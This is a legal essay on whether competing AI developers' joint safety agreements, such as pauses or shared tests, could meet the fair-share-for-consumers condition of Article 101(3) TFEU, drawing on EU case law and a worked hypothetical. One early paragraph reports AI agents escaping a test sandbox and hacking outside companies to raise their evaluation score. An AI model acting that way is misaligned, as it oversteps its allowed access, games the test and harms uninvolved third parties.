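# Fair share for consumers under Article 101(3) TFEU when AI safety benefits reach society at large

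## How EU law exempts agreements between rivals, and what AI developers might agree

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, but exempts those that do enough good. Companies that rely on the exemption must show, among other things, that consumers receive a fair share of the agreement's benefits. This requirement is awkward for AI safety agreements, in which competing AI developers limit what they do in order to reduce harm from AI. The people who use and pay for AI would face higher prices or a longer wait for new models, while much of the protection would go to people who do not use AI, including people not yet born.

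Neither the European Commission (the EU's executive and main competition authority) nor any court is known to have applied the exception to an AI safety agreement. How it would apply has to be inferred from the Treaty, cases about other industries and the Commission's guidelines.

### The prohibition and its exception

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between undertakings (roughly, businesses) that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. One of the Treaty's examples is an agreement to limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment. A promise between rivals to hold back new AI models comes close to that wording. The companies need not sign anything, because Article 101(1) also covers "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly substitute cooperation for the risks of competing. A prohibited agreement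 is void, the Commission can fine each party up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and customers can sue for their losses.

Article 101(3) lifts the prohibition if an agreement meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress.
- Fair share: consumers must receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
- Indispensability: the agreement must contain no restriction that the parties could do without and still achieve the benefit.
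- Remaining competition: the agreement must not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

An agreement must meet all four conditions, so even one that would prevent a great deal of harm fails if consumers do not get their fair share. Whoever attacks the agreement must prove that it restricts competition, and the parties must then prove that it meets the conditions. Until 2004, companies could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an exemption. Now they assess their own agreements, and they may not learn that they were wrong until an authority or a court examines the matter years later.

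Companies rely heavily on two Commission documents for that self-assessment. The 2004 Guidelines explain Article 101(3) in general (it was then Article 81(3)). The 2023 Guidelines cover cooperation between competitors, including sustainability agreements in Chapter 9. Publishing guidelines limits the Commission's discretion. It cannot depart from them in a particular case without good reason, because companies are entitled to equal treatment and to rely on what it has published. The guidelines do not bind the EU courts or national courts, since the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Treaty. Four AI developers could therefore follow the 2023 Guidelines closely, face no objection from the Commission, and still lose a damages claim brought by a customer in a national court.

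### Markets, and harm that falls outside them

The fair share test depends on where the relevant market ends. That market consists of the products and the area within which the agreement restricts competition. To define it for AI assistants, authorities would usually ask whether a lasting price rise of 5 or 10% would make enough customers switch to something else that the rise would be unprofitable. If customers would stay, AI assistants form a market of their own, but if many would go back to search engines, the market is wider. A benefit that arises outside the relevant market is an out-of-market benefit, and whether such benefits count is the main legal difficulty for AI safety.

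AI safety produces many benefits for society at large because so much of the harm from AI is a negative externality, a cost that falls on someone who took no part in the activity that caused it. For example, OpenAI revealed on July 21, 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The break-in harmed companies that had no part in the test, and the price of an OpenAI subscription would not have included the cost of that harm.

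The same problem weakens the incentive to prevent harm. A developer that delays a model for more testing bears all the losses in sales and market position, while strangers receive much of the benefit. Competition can make this worse, since customers may switch to a rival that did not wait, and a similar model then reaches the public anyway. This is the "prisoner's dilemma" in the Axios headline. Every developer might prefer that all of them wait, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. A binding joint commitment would change these incentives.

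### The calls for coordination in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other leading laboratories signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not propose a private agreement between developers.

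Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. The first step in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is for each company to give outside evaluators access close to that of employees, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. The next is for frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The support he had in mind was mediation by the US government or a narrow antitrust waiver. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the essay did not mention Europe.

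The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is mainly about legislation and sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejects a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable. The proposed speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

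Under Article 101, the legal form of such a measure matters more than its length. Article 101 does not cover Anthropic's 14-day wait, because the company decided on it alone. Nor would it apply if EU or national legislation required every developer to wait and left them no choice. Rivals need the Article 101(3) exception when they agree on such a measure among themselves. A US waiver would not remove that need, because EU competition law applies to agreements that companies carry out in the EU, wherever they made them.

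Companies' separate decisions can be hard to distinguish from joint ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI said within hours that his company would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). A few days later, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). A lawsuit soon followed, alleging that four AI companies' public agreement to slow down was an illegal pact to shortchange paying customers (Euronews, 2026, *For once, Big Tech agreed on something*). Whatever the outcome, the complaint raises the question that the fair-share condition is meant to address, which is what customers got for their money.

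Some forms of cooperation carry more risk than others. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper on US antitrust policy, lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooling resources among the useful ways laboratories could cooperate. Two laboratories that test each other's models and publish the results take little or nothing away from customers. An agreement to pause does take something away, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that US antitrust law might prevent one. A joint test becomes the same kind of restriction if the parties promise not to sell a model that fails it.

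### Where the Commission stands

In September 2026 the Commission's president called for pacing frontier AI, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). At about the same time, the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition in AI mitigates risk, as reported in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The two positions are compatible, because one can want the law to slow development and still distrust a slowdown that companies arrange themselves. Neither statement changes the legal test, but the antitrust chief's remark should worry any developer that hopes to use Article 101(3), because it casts doubt on the premise that less rivalry would make AI safer. The US official quoted in the same Law360 report was more open to cooperation, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding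 whether they were a problem. By October, however, the Trump administration had dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Constantin's article on Altman is nearly right that Europe has nobody to ask for a waiver. Companies can no longer apply for an exemption, but they can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new or unresolved question, though a guidance letter would not bind a court. The Commission may also declare on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, if the EU's public interest requires it. Developers have been making their argument in Europe as well. Google DeepMind and Anthropic contend that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could reduce cybersecurity risks and avoid a race to the bottom, according to Borak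 (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*.

In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) described a critical tension between cooperation that could make AI safer and competition law, which exists to protect rivalry. They called the potential conflicts underexplored. The fair-share condition is fairly simple to state when the gains from cooperation go to customers. The safety improvements must be worth at least as much to them as what they lose through higher prices or lower output. It is much less clear how the condition applies when most of the gains go to other people.

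### A hypothetical agreement

In a hypothetical case, four developers that together account for most AI sales in the EU agree not to release any model above a stated level of capability until it has passed a joint safety test. The EU has 450 million residents, of whom 150 million are users, meaning direct or indirect customers for the products the agreement covers. Each user loses 30 euros a year because prices are higher and better models arrive later, which adds up to 4.5 billion euros a year. The other 300 million residents are non-users. They lose nothing, and may gain a good deal if the test stops a model that would have helped someone attack a hospital or a power grid. These figures are all chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of the real market.

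Only protection that would not exist without the agreement counts as a benefit of it. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure their models against cyberattack and report serious incidents. Constantin notes that these duties have applied since August 2025. The four developers' agreement adds a test they designed together and a promise to withhold any model that has not passed it.

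Assume also that the agreement restricts competition within the meaning of Article 101(1), and that it meets every condition of Article 101(3) other than fair share. These are generous assumptions. To meet the efficiency condition, the test must actually reduce harm, and the developers would need evidence that it does. Companies that hold most of the market would find it difficult to meet the condition on remaining competition, although they could point out that they still compete on price, features and every model below the threshold.

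Indispensability may be the hardest of the three to prove, and an opponent could quote Amodei against the developers. Both essays describe a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and push one another to improve. The November essay gives an example from recruitment: when candidates tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies soon take an interest in the practice. The opponent could argue that, if competition can do this, rivals don't need an agreement. Amodei's answer is that the commercial race to the bottom is also real, and that AI is now advancing too fast for leading by example to be enough. A court might not accept this, but the hypothetical assumes that it does, so the exemption depends on whether the 150 million users receive a fair share of the benefit.

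## Who counts as a consumer, and how much is a fair share

In Article 101(3), "consumer" has a broader meaning than in ordinary speech, where it means a private person who buys things for their own use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004), or 2004 Guidelines, define consumers as all direct or indirect users of the products that the agreement covers. They include manufacturers that use the product as an input, wholesalers, retailers and private individuals. A factory that buys industrial machinery and a person who buys an ice cream are both consumers in this sense.

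The Commission then restates the definition as the parties' customers and subsequent purchasers, which is slightly narrower because it leaves out people who use a product without buying it, such as a passenger who relies on a car's tyres. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), or 2023 Guidelines, keep only the narrower wording, "direct and indirect customers". The Commission probably intended no change, since it cited the 2004 definition as its source. The difference matters more for AI than for ice cream, because many people use AI without buying it.

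Akman (2008) observed in *‘Consumer’ versus ‘Customer’* that "consumer" in EU competition law means "customer", including customers in the middle of the supply chain. An agreement might therefore satisfy the fair-share condition largely through gains to businesses, even if little of the benefit reaches private individuals.

### The Treaty in French and German

The French text of Article 101(3) reserves the fair share for "utilisateurs" (users), as shown in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Article 101 et 102 du TFUE* (2008). The German text reserves it for "Verbraucher" (consumers), as shown in *Artikel 101 und 102 AEUV*, a copy from Austria's competition authority, the BWB. All the official language versions have equal authority. When they differ, the Court of Justice looks at the purpose and structure of the rule instead of choosing one version.

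In German law, "Verbraucher" usually means a private individual. On that reading, a hospital or software company that buys access to an AI model would not be a consumer, and the developers would not have to compensate it for a price rise. The French term "utilisateurs" includes hospitals and software companies, along with people who use a product without paying for it. Neither word covers someone with no connection to the product.

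The Court has settled that businesses count as consumers, in terms close to the French text. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023) concerned rules that required FIFA and UEFA, football's governing bodies, to approve any new club competition. The Court held that the fair-share condition requires the gains to have a positive impact on "all users, be they traders, intermediate consumers or end consumers". It listed national football associations, clubs, players, spectators and television viewers among the users in that case. Several of these are not customers in any ordinary sense. A professional player, for example, sells work to a club.

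### Full compensation

Under the 2004 Guidelines, consumers receive a "fair share" if the benefits that reach them at least make up for the harm the restriction causes them. This rule of full compensation does not entitle them to a set fraction of the benefits or to part of every gain, and the companies may keep whatever is left over. In the hypothetical agreement, users therefore need benefits worth at least the 4.5 billion euros a year that they lose, whatever the agreement is worth to everyone together. If it were worth 50 billion and users received only 4 billion of that, it would fail.

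The European Commission accepts that better quality can compensate consumers for a price increase, and that valuing quality requires judgment. Companies need only provide estimates and other data as far as reasonably possible, but they must show that the improvement has real value for consumers in the relevant market. If the benefits arrive later than the harm, they must be larger to make up for the delay.

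The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, disputes that consumers must be fully compensated. Its paper *What is a fair share for consumers in Article 101(3) TFEU?* concludes from the case law that an agreement need only confer "appreciable objective advantages". The ACM has also argued from the text that consumers are entitled to a fair share rather than all the benefits, and that what is fair always depends on the context. The Treaty's wording allows this reading, because "fair" does not obviously mean "enough to cancel the harm". The reading is harder to reconcile with the football judgment, since users who lose more than they gain have not experienced a positive impact. Developers assessing their own agreement would take a considerable risk by relying on the ACM's view.

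### The safer tyre

In its 2004 Guidelines, the Commission illustrates the rule with a safety improvement. An agreement lets two tyre manufacturers bring a new and substantially safer tyre to market three years earlier. It also increases their market power, and they raise prices by 5%. The Commission thinks it likely that early access to the better tyre outweighs the price rise.

Suppose a set of tyres costs 400 euros and the increase is 20 euros. Drivers who buy in the first three years pay the extra 20 euros and get a safer tyre that would not otherwise be on sale. Drivers who buy in the fourth year also pay the extra 20 euros if the manufacturers still have their market power, but they get nothing in return, because the tyre would have been on sale by then without the agreement. The Commission requires companies to take account of this later harm. If sales are steady and the higher price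 lasts ten years, buyers in all ten years pay for a benefit that only buyers in the first three receive. To offset this, early access would have to be worth about 67 euros a set to the early buyers, ignoring any discount for time. The Commission's example gives no value for the added safety and no duration for the price increase, so its answer is best read as a judgment that the safety gain is large.

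The tyre is an easy case because it protects the person who pays for it. Elsewhere in the same document, the Commission describes a tyre made of separate cells, which does not collapse after a puncture. It counts both the added safety and not having to carry a spare as benefits. A tyre that holds together at speed also protects pedestrians and people in other cars, but the Commission does not mention them.

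Some AI safety measures are like the tyre. A joint test might catch a coding assistant that is prone to deleting its owner's files, which would protect the same customers who have to wait for the test. A test that catches a model capable of helping someone attack a power grid also protects customers, but no more than everyone else connected to the grid. The timing is also less favourable than in the Commission's example, where customers get a better product early. The AI developers' customers get one late, so the safety gain has to make up for the delay as well as any price increase.

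### The sliding scale

The 2004 Guidelines require greater benefits for more serious restrictions. If a restriction is limited and the benefits are substantial, the Commission normally sees no need for a detailed analysis of the fair-share condition, provided that the agreement meets the other three. A serious restriction with small benefits is very unlikely to meet the condition. When the restriction and the benefits are both substantial, the parties need a careful analysis that accounts for how competition drives efficiency and innovation over the long run.

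Two laboratories that only test each other's models are near the lenient end of this scale, and the four developers in the hypothetical agreement are near the other. Part of the scale is arithmetic, since a larger gain is needed to offset a larger loss. The allowance for innovation is harder for the developers to satisfy. An opponent would say that 30 euros a year covers higher prices and a known delay, but not the improvements that nobody will make because the developers compete less with one another. That loss is difficult to estimate, and the developers bear the burden of proof.

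### Winners and losers among consumers

An agreement can meet the fair-share condition even if some consumers are worse off. The main authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), which concerned a register through which lenders in Spain would share information on borrowers' debts and defaults. Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, objected that some applicants would face higher interest rates or be unable to borrow at all. The Court accepted that this could happen, but held that it did not in itself prevent the register from meeting the condition. The condition depends on the effect on all consumers in the relevant markets taken together, not on each of them individually.

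The Court accepted that borrowers as a group might gain. Lenders who cannot tell reliable borrowers from unreliable ones charge everybody for the risk, and a register reduces that problem. It could also make more credit available overall and help keep people from taking on too much debt. The Court left it to the Spanish courts to verify these advantages if they first found that the register restricted competition.

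Suppose the joint test in the hypothetical agreement prevents data leaks and faulty actions that would have cost 60 million of the users 90 euros each, and does nothing for the other 90 million. The benefit is 5.4 billion euros and the loss is 4.5 billion, so users as a group gain a net 900 million. The agreement therefore passes under the group rule, although three in five users are each 30 euros worse off.

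The Court and the Commission describe the required result slightly differently. In *Asnef-Equifax*, the Court required the overall effect on consumers to be "favourable". The Commission asks for an effect that is "at least neutral" and, in the 2023 Guidelines, cites that judgment in support. An agreement that left users no better or worse off would satisfy the Commission's wording, but perhaps not the Court's. Estimates of AI safety benefits are unlikely to be precise enough for this difference to decide a case, but developers should still aim for a clear gain.

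The football judgment may limit the group rule more seriously. When an agreement restricts competition by its very nature and affects different categories of users, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires an examination of whether, and how far, it benefits each category. A promise between rivals to withhold products could well be such a restriction. On a strict reading, gains to some subscribers could offset losses to other subscribers, but gains to business customers could not. A milder reading is that the court must look at each category before reaching an overall view. The judgment cites *Asnef-Equifax* with approval, which supports the milder reading, but the Court also requires the gain to each category to be "real and concrete", which supports the strict one. Developers would be safer with evidence of benefits to each main category of user.

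### Which AI users are consumers

Subscribers to an AI assistant are direct customers and count as consumers. So does a software company that pays for access to a model and builds a legal research tool on it, because the model is an input to its product. The law firms that buy the tool are indirect customers. If the software company passes part of a price increase on to them, an assessment should count that part only once. For example, if the developer charges the software company 10 euros more and the company passes on 6, the company bears 4 and the law firms bear 6, for a total loss of 10 euros.

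People who use a free version of an assistant should count as consumers, although the word "customer" fits them less well because they pay nothing. They still use the product, and EU competition authorities already treat free services such as search engines as products with markets of their own, partly because users supply valuable data. The Court's list in the football case also included television viewers, without distinguishing those who pay from those who watch for free. The harm to free users may be a longer wait for better models, tighter limits on use or more advertising, rather than a higher price.

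The law firm's clients are a harder case. They buy legal advice, some of which the tool helped to produce. EU rules on competition damages offer a rough guide. They treat people who bought something "derived from or containing" the affected product as indirect purchasers. The research tool contains the model, and the advice arguably derives from it. Bread does not derive from a model merely because the baker's accountant uses one. A workable test would be whether the model, or something built on it, reaches the person in a recognisable form, and whether the agreement could noticeably affect what that person pays or receives. This test is an inference from the existing rules, since neither set of guidelines limits how remote an indirect customer may be.

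Developers would have good reason to argue for a more generous test of who counts as a consumer. Suppose the protection from their agreement is worth 20 euros a year to each EU resident, and the law lets developers count this benefit for every consumer. With 150 million users, the benefit is 3 billion euros, which is less than the 4.5 billion those users lose. Counting another 100 million residents who only shop at businesses that use AI would raise the benefit to 5 billion. These shoppers might lose a few cents each through higher prices, so the total loss would hardly change and the agreement would pass. Courts would probably reject this argument because it would leave the limit to consumers with very little meaning.

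Some people use AI only through a public service. When a city buys an AI assistant to answer questions about housing benefit, the city is the customer, but a resident who asks it questions fits the 2004 definition of an indirect user. The resident is not a subsequent purchaser and fits the phrase "indirect customer" only loosely. The better view is that the resident counts as a consumer, because a worse or delayed model would directly affect the service they receive, just as it would if a private company provided the service.

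Patients whose scans a public hospital analyses with AI have a weaker claim to count as consumers, because they never operate the system and may not know it exists. But the hospital uses the model as an input to their care, much as the software company uses one in its research tool. If a private clinic's paying patient is an indirect customer, it would be odd to exclude a public patient only because taxes cover the bill. Developers could reasonably include public patients, but should check that their agreement still passes if these patients are left out.

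### People about whom an AI system decides

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to rank job applications, and an applicant doesn't get an interview because the system misread a career break. The mistake harms the applicant, but the employer is the customer. The applicant has not bought or used the system and receives no service that contains it.

In *Asnef-Equifax*, the people whom the lenders assessed counted as consumers because they wanted to buy credit from the lenders that shared the register. Someone who applies for a loan from a bank that uses AI to decide is in a similar position. They are trying to buy a service that the model helps to provide, so they may be an indirect customer of the developer. The reasoning in *Asnef-Equifax* does not seem to cover a job applicant, who is offering to sell their work.

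The football judgment gives the applicant a better argument, since the Court listed players among the users, and players sell their work too. But the players take part in the competitions that FIFA and UEFA organise, and the rules directly limit where they may play. An applicant has no comparable relationship with an AI developer. *Harm to Workers in EU Competition Law* argues for a wider view, in which harm to anyone who deals with the companies in a market, including workers, would be enough to justify intervention. That argument concerns workers harmed when employers restrict competition with one another. It would not obviously cover an applicant who deals only with the developer's customer.

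As the law stands, then, the job applicant is probably a non-user. Data protection and discrimination law still protect applicants during recruitment. In *Asnef-Equifax*, the Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach to privacy, holding that concerns about sensitive personal data were not, as such, a matter for competition law.

The same applicant may also subscribe to an AI assistant at home, and is then a consumer if the agreement covers that assistant. Fairer treatment by an employer's recruitment system would still come from a different product, perhaps in a different market. Whether the developers could count that benefit towards the applicant's fair share depends on how the law treats out-of-market benefits.

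## What the Mastercard judgment says about benefits in another market

A subscriber to an AI assistant can pay for an agreement in one market and benefit from it in another, for example through fairer treatment by an employer's recruitment system. The starting point for such cases is paragraph 43 of the 2004 Guidelines, in which the European Commission weighs harm against benefit within each relevant market. Companies cannot normally offset harm to consumers in one market with gains to consumers in another, unrelated market. They can count gains in another market only if the two markets are related and the consumers in them are "substantially the same".

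Suppose two manufacturers agree on a common printer design that adds 20 euros to the price of a printer and saves its owner 30 euros on ink. Printers and ink may be separate markets, but the people who buy one also buy the other, so the saving counts. If the agreement instead made home printers more expensive and large office copiers cheaper, the saving on copiers would not count, because it would go to different customers.

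### Where the exception comes from

The exception grew out of *Compagnie Générale Maritime* (2002), in which shipping lines had fixed prices for carrying containers overland to and from ports and claimed that this brought benefits for sea transport. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) accepted in principle that benefits on other markets could count. It included benefits to any service whose quality or efficiency the agreement might improve, because the Treaty refers to technical or economic progress without requiring a specific link to the relevant market. The European Commission read this more narrowly, stressing in a footnote to the 2004 Guidelines that the same shippers had bought both the land and the sea transport.

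The General Court repeated the broad version at paragraph 248 of *GlaxoSmithKline* (2006). GlaxoSmithKline charged Spanish wholesalers more for medicines they exported than for those they sold in Spain, and argued that limiting this trade protected its research budget. Some of those who stood to gain were future patients who would need medicines that did not exist yet. The court annulled the Commission's refusal of an exemption because the Commission had not examined this argument properly, but it did not decide whether the argument was correct. The 2004 Guidelines had cited that refusal for the rule that the link between an agreement and its benefits must normally be direct.

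AI developers would prefer the broad version, since safer AI might protect the services that hospitals, banks and power grids provide. But both rulings concerned the efficiency condition, as the UK Supreme Court later pointed out in *Sainsbury’s Supermarkets Ltd v Visa Europe Services LLC and others* (2020). They address where a benefit may arise and leave open who must receive it.

### Star Alliance

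The Commission went further than paragraph 43 in a case about airlines. In 2008, Air Canada, Continental, Lufthansa and United agreed to share revenue and coordinate prices, capacity and schedules on flights between Europe and North America. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Report* (2013), the Commission focused on premium passengers flying between Frankfurt and New York because that route was the least likely to qualify for an exemption. Lufthansa and Continental had competed on it, and a shortage of airport slots made it hard for other airlines to replace the lost competition.

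The airlines argued that their cooperation also improved connecting journeys, such as Prague to New York through Frankfurt. Under paragraph 43, they would have had to show that the passengers on those routes were substantially the same as those flying between Frankfurt and New York. The Commission instead accepted "considerable commonality" between the two groups. *Ray of Hope for Airline Alliances*, an aviation law journal article, describes this as the first time the Commission accepted an argument based on out-of-market benefits.

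The change was limited, because the Commission counted only gains to passengers who also travelled on the Frankfurt-New York route, as it explained in a statement reprinted as TravelDailyNews' *Antitrust*. On that approach, the benefit of a smoother connection counts for a passenger who flies to New York sometimes from Frankfurt and sometimes from Prague, but not for one who always starts in Prague. Even with the wider test, the Commission found that the gains did not outweigh the harm.

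The decision is also a weak precedent. The airlines committed for ten years to give up slots and let competitors sell tickets on their flights, and the European Commission closed the case without concluding whether they had broken the law. In August 2024 it opened new proceedings over the same joint venture. Developers could cite the case as evidence that the Commission may be flexible about how far two groups must overlap, but the case does not support counting gains to people outside the harmed group.

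### How a card payment works

The leading judgment on gains in another market, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014), concerns a fee that one bank pays another whenever somebody uses a card. Suppose a customer pays 100 euros in a shop:

1. The customer's bank keeps 90 cents as an interchange fee and sends 99.10 euros to the shop's bank.
2. The shop's bank keeps another 10 cents and pays the shop 99 euros.
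3. The customer's bank spends some of its 90 cents on making its cards attractive, for example through cashback, air miles or travel insurance.

The amounts are invented, but the proportions are realistic. The UK Supreme Court noted that the interchange fee typically made up about 90% of what the merchants in its case paid to accept cards. Mastercard set a default level for the fee but did not receive it. The default applied unless two banks agreed on something else, which in practice they did not, because the customer's bank had no reason to accept less and the shop's bank had no reason to offer more. The shop's bank then passed the whole fee on to the shop.

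Banks compete for cardholders in the issuing market and for merchants in the acquiring market. In 2007 the Commission found that the default fee restricted competition in the acquiring market, because it inflated a charge that banks might otherwise have competed to reduce. Merchants and their customers bore the harm, while cardholders received rewards partly funded by the fee.

### What the Court decided

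Mastercard and several banks challenged the Commission's decision and lost in the General Court in 2012. On appeal, Lloyds Banking Group argued that the General Court had considered only the benefits to merchants and ignored cardholders. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated this argument as a question about the efficiency condition (paragraphs 234 to 243).

The Court first excluded the general benefits of paying by card. Because the card system could operate without the interchange fee, only advantages that resulted specifically from the fee could count. The same reasoning could weaken the four AI developers' case. If they could run their joint test without promising to withhold models that fail it, the benefits of testing would not help justify the promise. They could rely only on the extra harm the promise prevents.

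Although Lloyds lost, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted part of its argument. The Court held that the assessment of a two-sided system like Mastercard's must, in principle, include the advantages on both sides. Such a system serves two groups of customers who affect each other. Merchants have more reason to accept cards when many people carry them, and vice versa. If the fee had brought merchants some appreciable advantage, even one too small on its own to compensate for the harm, the combined gains of merchants and cardholders could have justified it.

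Suppose merchants lose 100 million euros a year because of the fee and gain 20 million from it, while cardholders gain 90 million. The total gain of 110 million exceeds the loss, so the fee could meet the efficiency condition even though merchants are 80 million worse off.

Under paragraph 242, gains on a separate but connected market cannot by themselves make up for the harm when nobody has proved any appreciable advantage in the harmed market, "in particular" where the consumers in the two markets are not substantially the same. If merchants gain nothing, the size of the cardholders' gain therefore makes no difference.

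Mastercard's appeal failed on this point because the General Court had found no proof that merchants benefited from the fee. A larger number of cards might make the system more useful to merchants, but it also made refusing cards riskier for them. The developers could face a similar problem, because a joint test might give users better products while making it harder for them to switch to a smaller rival that cannot afford the test.

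The appellants also complained that the General Court had required every group to receive the same share of the benefit. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied in paragraph 248 that merchants had to benefit as well as cardholders, but not necessarily to the same extent. This does not allow merchants to end up worse off. If they lost 100 million and gained 100 million while cardholders gained 300 million, merchants would be fully compensated despite receiving the smaller share.

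### Three ways to read the judgment

On a same-market reading, gains count only if they arise in the harmed market, and they must cover all of the harm there. This reading follows the opening of paragraph 43. It cannot be right for the efficiency condition, because the Court held that cardholders' gains were in principle relevant, but it might still be right for the fair-share condition.

A gateway reading is much more generous to the parties. Once they prove an appreciable gain in the harmed market, gains in connected markets count in full, no matter who receives them. The Court came very close to this reading in paragraph 241, but only for the efficiency condition.

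The Court of Justice of the European Union may not have separated the two conditions sharply. When the appellants asked why cardholders' gains alone could not satisfy the "first two conditions", the Court simply referred them back to its earlier reasoning. That reasoning also relied on the passage about the fair-share condition in *Asnef-Equifax*, which considers the effect on all consumers in the relevant markets.

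The third possibility is a same-consumer reading, in which who gains matters more than the market in which they gain. It explains both the shipping case, where the same shippers bought both services, and the Commission's treatment of the airlines. The phrase "in particular" in paragraph 242 is a difficulty for this reading. If it were enough for the consumers to be the same, the Court could have limited the paragraph to cases where they differ. As written, it may require some gain in the harmed market even when they are the same. English was the language of the case, so another language version cannot settle the point.

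### Sainsbury's v Visa

These differences mattered when Sainsbury's, Asda, Argos and Morrisons sued over interchange fees in the UK. The judges who heard the claims disagreed about what a fair share required. Phillips J adopted the gateway reading. He thought merchants could be worse off, provided they received some advantage and merchants and cardholders together gained on balance. Popplewell J held that merchants' benefits must at least match their own losses. The Court of Appeal agreed with Popplewell J, and Visa appealed.

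The UK Supreme Court dismissed Visa's appeal on this point. It accepted the gateway approach for the efficiency condition but required full compensation for merchants under the fair-share condition. In the example where merchants lose 100 million and gain 20 million while cardholders gain 90 million, the fee would meet the efficiency condition but would not give merchants a fair share.

The UK Supreme Court rejected Visa's argument mainly because it would make the fair-share condition redundant. If the same total decided both conditions, every agreement that met one would also meet the other. The Supreme Court also rejected Visa's reliance on the reply about the "first two conditions". In its view, the Court of Justice had explained only why cardholders' gains were not enough on their own, and had not decided what would be enough for a fair share.

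It found better guidance in the opinion of Paolo Mengozzi, the Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice in the Mastercard case. Mengozzi concluded that the consumers who are harmed must, in principle, be the ones compensated. Otherwise competition authorities would favour one group of consumers at the expense of another, which he did not consider a purpose of competition law.

The argument that the fair-share condition would become redundant is persuasive, because the Treaty lists the two conditions separately. Mengozzi's opinion carries less weight, since the Court of Justice need not follow its Advocates General and did not adopt this part of the opinion. The UK Supreme Court acknowledged that its own guidance lacked the authority of a Court of Justice judgment, and it chose not to refer the question to that court. The UK judgment doesn't bind courts in the EU, but its analysis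 of the point is detailed and consistent with the 2004 Guidelines, so a national court might well follow it.

The judgment supports the same-consumer reading more than the same-market reading. Merchants had to receive full compensation, but the guidance on fair share did not require all of it to arise in the acquiring market. The judges also quoted, apparently with approval, the Commission's exception for related markets with substantially the same consumers.

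### European Superleague

In the football judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the fair-share condition to groups that do not all buy the same thing in the same market, which makes a strict same-market reading hard to defend. A supporter of the gateway reading might also cite the judgment as a sign that the Court is willing to take a broad view of who benefits.

But the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the rules of FIFA and UEFA had harmed all of these groups, by depriving clubs and players of the chance to take part in new competitions and spectators and viewers of the chance to watch them. It did not allow losses to be offset by gains to people who had lost nothing. In the AI case, the 300 million non-users have lost nothing, so the judgment gives developers little reason to expect the non-users' gains to count.

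A separate part of the judgment, on rules governing the commercial and media rights to competitions, helps the developers slightly more. As Lawyers Week's *The FIFA and UEFA rules on prior approval of interclub football competitions* reports, the Court left it to the commercial court in Madrid to decide whether those rules might benefit different stakeholders in football, for instance by redistributing profits in a spirit of solidarity. This is hard to reconcile with Mengozzi's view that competition law should stay out of distribution. But the possible beneficiaries were all involved in football, and the Court did not decide that the redistribution would justify the rules.

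### The hypothetical agreement under each reading

Suppose the developers' promise to withhold failing models reduces leaks and faulty actions in the AI products themselves, and that this improvement is worth 5 euros a year to each of the 150 million users, or 750 million euros in total. Suppose the promise also makes online banking safer, because criminals have less access to dangerous models, and that this is worth 20 euros a year to each of the EU's 450 million residents. The banking benefit is then 9 billion euros, of which users of the AI products receive 3 billion. Assume for now that online banking is a connected market.

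The users' loss is still 4.5 billion euros a year. The table shows what happens if each reading governs the fair-share condition.

| Reading | Gains that count | Total (euros) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same market | Users' gains from AI products | 0.75 billion | Fails |
| Gateway | Everyone's gains from AI products and banking | 9.75 billion | Passes |
| Same consumers | Users' gains from AI products and banking | 3.75 billion | Fails |

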